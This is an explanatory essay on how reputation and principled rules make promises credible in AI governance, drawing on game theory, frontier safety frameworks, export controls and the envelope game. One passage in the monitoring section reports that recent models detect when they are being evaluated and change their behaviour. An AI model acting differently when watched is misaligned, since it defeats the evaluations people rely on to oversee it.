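# How a Reputation for Keeping to Principles Makes Promises Credible in AI Governance

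## What makes a promise credible when nobody can enforce it?

A promise is credible when the people who hear it expect the promiser to keep it, even when breaking it would be to the promiser's advantage. In ordinary business, courts create much of that expectation, because a supplier who fails to deliver can expect a lawsuit. Enforcement is far weaker in AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and agreements through which societies try to steer artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test them for dangerous abilities and to hold back any models they cannot make safe, and states have promised one another restraint over weapons and technology. Often no court or treaty body can make them keep these promises.

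Suppose a developer announces that it will not release any model that can walk a novice through making a biological weapon until it has safeguards that reliably prevent this. A year later it has such a model, but the safeguards need three more months of work. It then learns that a rival with weaker safeguards is a few weeks from releasing an equally capable model. If the developer waits, it will lose customers, and the dangerous ability will probably reach the public anyway. Its managers may have been sincere when they made the announcement, but they now have reasons to break the promise that they did not have, or did not feel, at the time.

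In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of that idea, one obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models labs competing for a commercial prize, finds that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* leaves more room for restraint, because a firm in its model can pause alone and still benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid a disaster. The strength of a firm's incentive to release therefore depends on what it stands to gain by being first and how much it fears the outcome.

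*Defection* is breaking a promise or rule for an immediate gain. The *temptation* is how much more an actor would gain, once, by defecting than by keeping the promise. For the developer above, it is the business it would save by releasing now. A *commitment*, strictly speaking, is a stated course of action that the actor could not abandon later without a loss, if at all. AI companies use the word much more loosely, for almost any published pledge, including some they could withdraw by editing a web page. *Reputation* is what observers infer from an actor's past conduct about how it will behave next.

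### Why a sincere promise can stop being attractive

Economists call the developer's difficulty time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that looks best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem its standard form, and its simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and it would rather not pay for dams. If people believed that no dams were coming, they would stay away. But they can work out that once the houses are standing, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams.

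In a two-period version of the argument, people act in the first period partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. When the government plans at the start, it considers both the direct effects of its second-period policy and how expectations of that policy will change people's behaviour in the first period. By the second period, that earlier behaviour can no longer change, so the government considers only the direct effects and chooses a different policy. Kydland and Prescott show that the two calculations give the same policy only if expectations didn't influence the earlier behaviour, or if influencing it made no difference to the result.

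When people don't believe a promise, the harm falls partly on whoever made it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), published when the two economists won the economics prize, describes a government that announces low inflation. If employers and workers believe it and settle for small wage increases, the government can reduce unemployment for a while by letting inflation rise. But if employers and workers expect this, they build high inflation into wages from the start. The country then has high inflation without any extra jobs.

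A safety promise by an AI developer has much the same structure. While the promise is fresh, the developer benefits from the expectations it creates: legislators may see less need for a statute, a worried researcher may agree to join, and a rival may feel less hurried. Once those people have acted, the developer already has the benefit, and what remains is mostly the burden of keeping the promise. Nothing makes the people who decide later take account of what others expected earlier, and in a company they may well not be the people who made the promise. This problem can arise even when managers are not short-sighted, and Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that myopia is not the cause.

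### Promises and threats

Much of the theory of credibility grew out of the study of threats, especially nuclear ones, and not all of it applies to promises. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to benefit one who complies. A threat burdens its maker only when it fails, because only then does it have to be carried out, whereas a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because the other side has complied and is owed the benefit. A state can rely for decades on a threat it never has to carry out, but a developer that promises to hold back dangerous models has to act on that promise each time it builds one.

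Threats and promises also differ in who may release the speaker from them. Schelling (1956) explains in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threat works only if the person threatened cannot release the threatener from it. A promise is a commitment to the other party, and a bargain needs one whenever it leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to free his prisoner, who would gladly swear never to inform on him. Both would gain from the deal, but it fails because the prisoner cannot make the oath believable. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect the same kind of loss among AI agents that cannot make credible commitments to one another.

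### Who promises what to whom

Developers have made their most formal promises to governments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies, and eventually from fifteen, covering areas including product safety, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that the companies intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A further voluntary set in 2026 commits labs to four layers of safety controls and audits, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

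Developers also make promises to less formal audiences. They tell the public which models they will not release. They tell staff, many of whom could work elsewhere, that safety will count when it conflicts with revenue. They tell investors that the company will grow, and they tell rivals, sometimes only by implication, that they will hold back if others do. These promises can conflict. A company that has promised caution to the public and growth to its investors may at some point have to disappoint one of them.

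States make promises to allies (to defend them or share technology), to rivals (to limit an arsenal or refrain from a test) and to firms, which invest according to what the government says they may sell and to whom. States also face a version of the developer's problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trade-off between advancing a country's own AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it, one that sharpens when a government thinks other countries are not adopting such measures.

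Four kinds of instrument carry most of these promises.

- A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their time.) According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first appeared in September 2023, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025.
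- An if-then commitment is the usual building block of such a framework. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, it will have stated safeguards in place or stop work. The "if" refers to what the model can do, so this is not a threat against anybody. In the example worked through in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the trigger is an ability to advise a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then make sure that users cannot draw out that advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
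- An export control is a government rule that forbids firms to sell listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires them to get a licence first. For AI the most important goods are advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rule is law for the exporter, but allies who adopt matching controls are relying on something softer, namely the government's willingness to keep the rule when a sale looks attractive.
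- An arms-control treaty is an agreement between states to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons. Many provide for inspections or exchanges of data, and many let a party withdraw after giving notice. No police force stands above the parties, so a powerful state that cheats faces only what the others choose to do about it.

### What can stand behind a promise

Law is the most familiar support for a promise. Statutes have begun to turn pledges into duties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Each developer describes its own approach, so the law holds companies to promises they have largely drafted themselves. Legal duties can also disappear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 American order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, a duty that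 ended with a change of administration.

A contract gives a particular person the right to sue. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that could not be taken to court. But most of the people put at risk by AI have no contract with the developer. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, many potential harms fall on third parties, which also weakens the company's incentive to prevent them.

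A promiser can instead put a deposit at risk. Schelling imagines a house buyer who makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. The bet changes the buyer's incentives, and the seller can see that it does. But the seller might offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A deposit therefore works best when whoever controls it has no reason to give it back.

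The other supports depend on *monitoring*, which is how well outsiders can see whether the promiser kept its word, though monitoring itself imposes no penalty. Some promises are much easier to monitor than others. Anyone can check whether a company published a document, but it is much harder to establish whether the company tested a model honestly. The model's own behaviour can make this harder still. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this. When outsiders cannot observe whether a promise is kept, Schelling's remedy is to base the bargain on something they can observe, even if it is only a proxy for the conduct that matters.

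When nobody can enforce a promise, the promiser can still pledge its reputation, which Schelling calls a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. For this to work, outsiders must be able to learn both what the promiser said and what it then did. The promiser must also have future dealings to protect. Many agreements hold only because cheating today would destroy later opportunities that are worth more than the gain from cheating. Game theory studies how observers use a record of kept promises to predict future behavior.

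AI governance has relied heavily on this last support, partly because companies began publishing frameworks when the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was very young. The Carnegie Endowment argued for voluntary promises on the grounds that they would let developers try out methods that regulators could later adopt. Another reason is that developers compete across borders, and no single authority governs them all. Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and judges that the labs' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design but are the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems.

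Few people who study these promises think reputation is enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the strongest claim, that even a company that wants to develop AI safely cannot credibly promise to maintain its standards without outside enforcement. If that were true of every promise, Schelling's repeated bargains could not work either, so it is better read as a claim about promises that are very tempting to break. The Carnegie Endowment more cautiously reaches a similar practical conclusion, that we should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that regulation will have to back these commitments in the long run.

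### What a stated principle adds

*Principled consistency* means keeping to a publicly stated rule across cases, including those where doing so is against the promiser's interests. (Kydland and Prescott use "consistent" in nearly the opposite sense, for a policy that picks the best action afresh in every period.) Observers need the public statement to know what would count as a breach. If a developer has named a capability, a test and a required safeguard, its critics can check whether it kept its promise. A promise to "act responsibly" is too vague for this, because the developer can defend almost any release as responsible.

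Schelling uses wage bargaining to show why a demand is more credible when it rests on a principle. It is hard to believe that a negotiator will never budge from exactly $2.07½ an hour, since a few cents less would do nearly as well. A demand that wages keep up with the cost of living might produce the same figure, but it gives the negotiator a reason not to accept less. A negotiator who invokes a principle also has more to lose by giving way. If a government has always refused to recognise regimes imposed by force and invokes that principle again, backing down risks discrediting the principle, and its adversary knows this.

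Vague wording makes a promise less credible because people can see the loopholes before anyone uses them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on their policies for halting development when safeguards fall short, and the best four reached only 50%. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which lets xAI decide both whether the risks meet that standard and whether to act. Meta clearly promised to stop if its mitigations failed, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, the promise would no longer cover Meta's model if a rival released an equally dangerous one first.

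Some flexibility may still be worth having, and a developer can write it into the rule as an *escape clause*, a stated condition under which the promise no longer binds. The Carnegie Endowment suggests one for early if-then commitments that would let a developer stop adhering if someone who is not adhering comes close to building a more capable model. If the developer in the opening case had published a clause that covered its situation, it could release its model without breaking its word. But its promise would then have been *conditional* on rivals showing the same restraint, whereas a *unilateral* promise holds whatever they do. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the conditional promise would have had to judge the rivals' intentions as well as the developer's.

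## How does a record of kept promises make the next one believable?

Game theorists have two explanations of why people might believe an actor that has kept its promises so far. One is that the actor keeps its word because people would otherwise stop trusting it. The other is that people are unsure what kind of actor they are dealing with and treat its past conduct as evidence. A record plays a different role in each explanation, and one small game is enough to work through both.

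*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses a game in which a firm chooses high or low effort and a customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The same payoffs fit a promiser that keeps or breaks its word and an audience that trusts or distrusts it. Trusting here means acting on the promise, as when a legislator shelves a bill because developers have promised to test their models. Each cell of the table lists the promiser's payoff first and the audience's second.

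| | Audience trusts | Audience distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Promiser keeps** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Promiser breaks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The promiser gets one unit more by breaking the promise than by keeping it, whether or not the audience trusts it. An audience that can work this out will distrust the promise, and both sides will get 1. If the promise had been trusted and kept, the promiser would have got 2 and the audience 3. If they play only once, distrusting and breaking is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither side could gain by changing only its own. If the audience puts the chance of a kept promise at p, trusting is worth 3p to it and distrusting is worth 1 + p, so trusting makes sense once p reaches one half.

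### The threat of lost trust

Now suppose the promiser plays once a year with no fixed end. Each year it faces a new audience that knows everything the promiser has done before and cares only about that year. The results change if the audience has long-run plans of its own or sees the record imperfectly. The promiser's *discount factor*, a number δ between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about later years. With δ = 0.9, a payoff next year is worth nine tenths of the same payoff this year.

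Suppose that audiences trust the promiser as long as it has never broken its word, and that after a single breach they distrust it for ever. A promiser that always keeps its word gets 2 every year, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. If it breaks its word now, it gets 3 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so keeping promises is worthwhile when δ is at least 1/2. After a breach, the audiences expect more breaches, so distrust is their best reply and they carry out the punishment without being persuaded.

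The same reasoning works for other payoffs. Write g for the temptation and L for what the promiser loses in each period once trust has gone. The losses start next period, so together they are worth δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays when

g ≤ δL/(1 − δ).

With L = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9, so the promiser will resist any one-off gain up to nine times what trust is worth to it in a year. Now suppose the game also has a 30% chance of ending each year, perhaps because the company goes under or a competitor makes its product irrelevant. Next year's payoff then has only a 70% chance of arriving, so the effective δ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the limit falls to 1.7. The promiser values the future as much as before, but a gain less than a fifth as large is now enough to make it break its word.

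This condition does not depend on the length of the record. A promiser that has kept its promises for one year has the same reason to keep the next one as a promiser that has done so for twenty, because only the future value of trust matters. In this theory, audiences learn nothing new about the promiser from its record. Mailath points out that "reputation" here is a way of describing one equilibrium and adds nothing to the formal analysis.

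### Why the threat alone predicts so little

That calculation assumes, without justification, that audiences trust the promiser from the start. If every audience instead expects a breach, whatever the record shows, the promiser gets 0 for keeping its word and 1 for breaking it. Keeping its word also gains it nothing later, because the next audience will expect a breach too. So it breaks its word every year, as the audiences expected.

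With δ = 0.9, there is also an equilibrium in which audiences trust the promiser only in even-numbered years, and stop trusting it altogether if it ever breaks its word in one. The promiser keeps its word in even years and breaks it in odd ones, and nobody can do better by behaving differently.

These are instances of the *folk theorem*, which got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe the classic version, which says that if the players are patient enough, an infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for every feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. They proved that the theorem still holds when players discount the future and can only make threats they would want to carry out.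 The classic version had been open to the objection that punishing somebody forever may hurt the punishers, who would then not do it. Their proof covers all games with two long-lived players, and games with more than two under an extra condition. A similar result holds for short-lived audiences. According to Mailath, once δ reaches 1/2 in the keep-or-break game, the promiser's average payoff can be anything from 1 (nobody ever trusts it) to 2 (everybody always does).

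The threat of losing trust can therefore make a promise credible without a court, but it does not guarantee that people will believe the promise. Two developers with the same patience, temptations and spotless record could face different publics, one trusting and one cynical, and the theory would not explain why.

### The chain-store paradox

The threat also stops working altogether if everybody knows which period is the last. In that period the promiser has no later trust to protect, so it breaks its word and the audience distrusts it. In the period before, nothing the promiser does can prevent that distrust, so it breaks its word then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

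Selten (1974), *The Chain Store Paradox*, made this reasoning famous with a story about a threat. A chain store has branches in a series of towns, and in each town, one after another, a potential competitor decides whether to open a shop. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war, which loses money for both. Fighting the early entrants seems sensible because it might frighten off the rest. But the store has no reason to fight in the last town, so it will share there whatever has happened before. It then has no reason to fight in the second-last town either, and so on back to the first. Selten called the clash between plausible behaviour and the theory "disturbing" and thought explaining it would take a theory of limited rationality.

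Like someone keeping a promise, the store has to accept a loss today that benefits it only through what others expect tomorrow. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, imagines a thousand entrants and asks what the next one should think after the store has fought the first hundred. The theory has been wrong a hundred times in a row, but it still predicts that the store will share the market.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the problem to an assumption of complete certainty. In Selten's game, every entrant knows the store's motives, knows that the others know them, and so on. Nothing the store does can change their minds, so its past behaviour doesn't help them predict what it will do next. If the entrants are even slightly unsure of the store's motives or methods, its record can affect what they expect.

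### A small doubt about the promiser

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) let the entrants suspect that the store might be "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. The equivalent for promises is the *committed type*, an actor who always keeps the promise, whatever the consequences. An *opportunist* keeps a promise only when doing so benefits them in the long run. Observers cannot tell which type they face.

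An opportunistic store that shares a market even once reveals that it is opportunistic, and every later competitor will enter. So while many towns remain, it does better to fight, as a strong store would. The competitors can work this out too, so they stay away, and the store rarely has to fight. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a competitor gains half a unit if it enters and the store shares, and loses half a unit if the store fights. If the competitors think there is a one-in-ten chance that the store is strong, they stay out until only three towns are left. Even at one in a thousand, they stay out while more than ten towns remain.

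Uncertainty about the store's type can sustain a reputation in a game with a known end, but the temptation condition still applies, so the future has to be worth enough to the store. Suppose that fighting costs the store 1 and that each town where nobody enters is worth a to it. Kreps and Wilson find that if the store's discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), an opportunist gives in to the first entrant. The condition g ≤ δL/(1 − δ) gives the same threshold when g = 1 and L = a.

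Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that even less doubt can be enough. Every competitor may know that the store is an opportunist, as long as none can be sure that the others know it. Each then expects the store to fight to impress the others. By the same logic, a regulator who privately thinks a company is cynical may still have grounds to rely on its promises, if the company cares about the opinion of people who are less sure that it is cynical.

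The remaining companion paper, *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), moved from threats to cooperation. It studied two players who each do better by defecting in any single round, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. When both are known to be rational and the number of rounds is known, they defect in every round. But suppose one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. The number of rounds in which either player defects then has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game.

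That limit can be large. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and its victim gets −1. With a 1% chance that a player uses tit-for-tat, the proof's guarantee that a rational player will imitate it holds only while more than about 700 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the model in experiments and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well.

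A more serious objection is that the modeller chose what the players are unsure about. As Wolitzky notes, a small chance that the chain store *always shares* would change nothing. Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that a modeller could get any result by picking the right small uncertainty, and Fudenberg and Maskin proved something close to that. They showed that changing the kind of odd behaviour players suspect, while keeping its probability tiny, can produce the whole range of outcomes the folk theorem allows. If so, a theory of when people trust a promiser would depend on guessing exactly what they suspect about it.

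### A guarantee for promisers that keep their word

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, answered much of this objection. They asked how badly a patient player could do against a series of short-lived opponents who thought it *might* be committed, rather than how everybody would behave. The opponents may also suspect other things, such as that the promiser keeps its word only in alternate years, or that it will behave well until some date and then never again. The result requires only that they assign some positive probability, however small, to the type that always does what the player would most like to bind itself to do. In the keep-or-break game, that type always keeps its promises.

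The simplest case has only two possible types, committed and opportunist, and no randomising. Payoffs are averaged per period, so getting 2 in every period counts as 2. In any equilibrium, the opportunist either keeps its word forever and gets 2, or plans to break it for the first time in some period t. We can then ask what happens if it keeps its word in period t instead.

1. Before period t both types keep their promises, so the audience trusts and the promiser gets 2 each time.
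2. In period t the audience may see a breach coming and distrust. The promiser keeps its word anyway and gets 0.
3. The audience now concludes that it faces the committed type, because an opportunist would have broken the promise. It trusts from then on, and the promiser gets 2 each time.

The promiser loses only the payoff of 2 in period t. This lowers its average by 2δᵗ(1 − δ), which is largest in the first period (t = 0), so the promiser gets at least 2 − 2(1 − δ) = 2δ. An opportunist can follow the same course, so no equilibrium can give it less. With δ = 0.9, it is guaranteed at least 1.8. The equilibrium in which nobody ever trusts the promiser gives it only 1, so that equilibrium is no longer possible when δ is above 1/2.

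If the opportunist may randomise and the audience suspects other types too, one kept promise may not settle the matter. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a short proof for this harder case, and it rests on one line of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The committed type is certain to keep the promise. When the audience sees a kept promise, its belief that it faces the committed type therefore becomes

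new belief = old belief ÷ the probability it had given to a kept promise.

The audience distrusts only if it thinks the chance of a kept promise is one half or less. Each time it distrusts and the promiser keeps its word anyway, its belief in the committed type at least doubles. If that belief starts at 1%, six doublings bring it to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%, which is impossible. A promiser that always keeps its word will therefore meet distrust in at most six periods, however long the game lasts. Those periods could come at any time, but the worst case for the promiser is that they come first. It then gets 0 in each of the first six periods and 2 in every later one, an average of 2δ⁶, which is about 1.06 at δ = 0.9 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99.

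| Initial belief in the committed type | Most periods of distrust | Guarantee at δ = 0.9 | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 |

A promiser can always get at least 1 by breaking its word every time, so a guarantee of 1.06 adds very little and one of 0.77 adds nothing. A very patient promiser can overcome almost any degree of suspicion, since each tenfold drop in the audience's initial belief that it is committed adds only three or four periods of distrust. A moderately patient one needs an audience that already trusts it somewhat. If the audience is certain that no company is ever committed, its belief starts at zero and doubling can't raise it.

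Testing the promise often also helps, because distrust falls with the number of tests rather than the number of years. If a new audience comes every month, a promiser with a yearly δ of 0.9 has a monthly δ of about 0.991. It gets through six distrustful audiences in half a year instead of six years, which raises its guarantee from 1.06 to 1.90. Similarly, in Milgrom and Roberts's model, a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it.

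However, Fudenberg and Levine guarantee only the promiser's payoff, not its conduct. The audience trusts the promiser whenever the chance of a kept promise is just over one half, so the promiser would do best with a reputation for keeping its word slightly more than half the time. Mailath puts the value of that reputation at close to 2.5 per period, compared with 2 for always keeping promises. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2020) calculate how rarely a patient opportunist can keep its promises. Their formula gives a minimum of one third for the keep-or-break game, so in some equilibria an opportunist keeps only about one promise in three.

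In two thirds of the periods, the audience trusts and the promiser keeps its word half the time, for an average payoff of 2.5. In the other third, the audience distrusts and the promiser breaks its word and gets 1. The promiser therefore averages 2 overall, the same as it would have got by never breaking a promise. The audience averages only about 1.33, when it could have had 3. Other equilibria are much better for the audience, including one in which the promiser always keeps its word, but the theory does not determine which will occur. The guarantee alone therefore offers little reassurance to people who want safe models and not just prosperous developers.

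### What a kept promise teaches

The Bayes' rule calculation that limits the number of distrustful periods also shows which parts of a record deserve attention. The audience's belief rises in proportion to how surprising it was that the promise was kept, so keeping a promise that anyone would have kept does not raise it.

Suppose an audience thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is the committed type. The developer promises to publish a safety report with each new model, and does. Publishing takes little effort, so an opportunist would do it 95% of the time, while a committed developer always would. The audience therefore expected the promise to be kept with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.965. After the report comes out, the probability that the developer is committed rises to 0.30/0.965, or about 0.31.

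Now suppose the developer had promised to hold back a finished model until its safeguards were ready, and a rival was about to release. An opportunist would have waited only 20% of the time, so the audience put the chance of a kept promise at 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44. If the developer waits, the audience's belief that it is principled rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.44, or 0.68. Ten reports published on time would have raised that belief only to 0.42, and matching the effect of holding back the model would take more than thirty.

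| Promise kept | Chance that an opportunist keeps it | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap promise | 95% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Ten cheap promises | 95% each | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| One tempting promise | 20% | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Two tempting promises | 20% each | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The chain store's reputation follows the same pattern. In the early towns competitors stay out, so nobody tests the store and their belief that it is strong doesn't change. Even if one did enter, the others would learn nothing from a fight, because an opportunist would also fight at that stage. Beliefs change only near the end, when an opportunist might give in. If competitors initially put the chance that the store is strong at one in ten, a fight in the third-last town raises it to one in four, and another in the next town raises it to one in two.

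How much the audience learns from a case therefore depends on the temptation *relative to what the promiser has at stake*. An opportunist with a limit of 9 under the temptation condition will turn down a one-off gain of 5, just as a committed type would, so its refusal is almost no evidence of which type it is. An opportunist with a limit of 1.7 would take the 5, so a kept promise is strong evidence of commitment. The audience may reasonably believe both promisers next time, but for different reasons. Wolitzky stresses that a promiser that always keeps its word only has to persuade people that it will continue to do so, not that it is committed. If the audience's trust rests on the promiser's stake in the future and not on its type, that trust should weaken when the stake shrinks or the temptation grows, however long the record is.

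A breach is far more informative than a kept promise, at least in these models. The committed type never breaks its word, so one breach reduces the audience's belief that it faces that type to zero, whether the belief stood at 0.91 or any other level. Kreps and Wilson concede that they made reputation easy to destroy. They suspect that this also makes it powerful, because an opportunist will put up with a lot to protect a reputation that a single breach would end.

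To read a record this way, an audience has to judge what an opportunist would have done in each case. That is not hard for a published report. For a delayed model, it depends on how much revenue the developer gave up, how close the rival was, and whether the model was ready to release. The developer usually knows these things much better than outsiders do.

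## Why might following a principle earn more trust than judging each case?

Even when people cannot tell how strongly a promiser was tempted to break its word, they may still see how it made its decision. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper impresses us more than one who first asks how many pages it has, even if both do the work. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a game in which a player can choose not to find out what it would gain by breaking its word.

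### The envelope game

A promiser and a partner meet repeatedly. In each round, the promiser receives a sealed envelope containing the size of its temptation to break its word, which is usually low but occasionally high. The promiser chooses whether to open the envelope, then whether to keep its word. The partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. If the partner continues, another round follows with probability w.

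| What the promiser does | Promiser gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its word | a | b |
| Breaks it when the temptation is low (probability p) | cL | d |
| Breaks it when the temptation is high (probability 1 − p) | cH | d |

In a single round, the promiser always gains more by breaking the promise than by keeping it (cH > cL > a > 0), and breaking it always hurts the partner (b > 0 > d). The partner would also rather have no relationship than deal with a promiser that keeps its word only when the temptation is low (pb + (1 − p)d < 0).

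Suppose the partner leaves as soon as the promiser opens an envelope or breaks its word. A promiser that does neither gets a in every round, which is worth a + wa + w²a and so on, or a/(1 − w) in total. If it opens an envelope it will lose the partner anyway, so it may as well break its word and take whatever the envelope offers. On average that is pcL + (1 − p)cH. Leaving the envelope shut and keeping the promise is therefore an equilibrium when

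a/(1 − w) ≥ pcL + (1 − p)cH.

A more tolerant partner might allow looking and leave only after a breach. The promiser would then know the temptation each time, and it would have to prefer keeping its word even when the temptation was high:

a/(1 − w) ≥ cH.

For example, if a = 1 and w = 0.9, the relationship is worth a/(1 − w) = 10 to the promiser. Suppose the temptation is low (cL = 2) nine times out of ten and high (cH = 30) otherwise. A promiser that opens the envelope and finds 30 will break its word. But the average temptation is only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8, so a promiser that hasn't looked does better by keeping its word. If the partner gains 1 from a kept promise and loses 20 from a broken one, a promiser that never looks is worth 10 to the partner. One that looks, and breaks its word when the temptation is high, gives the partner an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per round,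 so the partner does better to leave.

With the other numbers unchanged, the same is true of any high temptation above 10 and up to 82. The partner can rely on a promiser that never looks, but not on one that weighs each case. The promiser gives up some payoff for this trust, because it would make about 20.5 if the partner tolerated its looking.

Although looking does the partner no harm in itself, Hoffman and colleagues show that the partner does better to watch for it as long as there is even a small chance that the promiser will look. They also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. In some, not looking took hold without anyone having to work out the mathematics. In others, the promisers always broke their word and the partners mostly left at once. That outcome is always an equilibrium of this game, so principled behaviour can earn trust here but isn't guaranteed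 to.

Not looking can earn trust even when the players interact only once. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) studies this case. The partner sees whether the promiser has looked at the temptation, then decides whether to deal with the promiser. In this version, a low temptation is not worth taking. Not looking works only if low temptations are common enough for a promiser that hasn't looked to keep its word, but not so common that the partner would accept an occasional breach. If keeping the promise is worth 1 to each side, breaking it gives the promiser 0 when the temptation is low and 5 when it is high, and the partner loses 20 from a breach in the high case, the chance of a low temptation must be between 80% and about 95%. The range is wider when the most tempting cases are also the most harmful. That may well be true of AI, since an unusually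 capable model can be both more profitable to release and more dangerous.

In much of ordinary business, nobody needs to care how the other side decides. A partner who could cut you out of one deal, but would lose a valuable relationship, will behave well even if they judge every deal by what they stand to gain. In the Harvard Gazette's *Playing the ‘envelope game’*, Yoeli says people should care whether a firm is principled when they have already handed over their data or become locked in, and the firm's temptation to misuse the data or lower its quality varies considerably over time. Safety promises seem to fit this description. Testing a model properly may usually cost a developer little, but occasionally a rival is close behind and a delay is very expensive. By then, legislators and staff have already relied on the promise.

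Someone who follows a principle can still weigh some consequences. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that we want politicians to think carefully about how many people a war would kill, but not about how it would affect their own chances of re-election. Similarly, a developer would study closely how dangerous its model was, but would not let lost revenue affect its decision.

### Do people trust those who don't check the cost?

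Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in two online experiments, reported in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. A participant could first pay to help somebody. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to the participant, who could keep it or return some. The researchers recorded whether participants chose to see the exact cost of helping before deciding in one experiment, and how long they took to decide in the other. In both, participants were more likely to help without calculating when observers could see how they had decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating helpers more, and the helpers were in fact more trustworthy. Two researchers who later used the study's supplementary material to plan their own experiments judged its effects generally small to medium.

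The result from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate when Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested it in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They repeated 26 online experiments, choosing 24 by letting social scientists bet on the outcomes and two, including this one, at random. The repeat of this experiment had 1,826 participants, up from 735 in the original analysis, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. However, Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one finding from each paper, and they warn that the outcome may not carry over to a paper's other findings.

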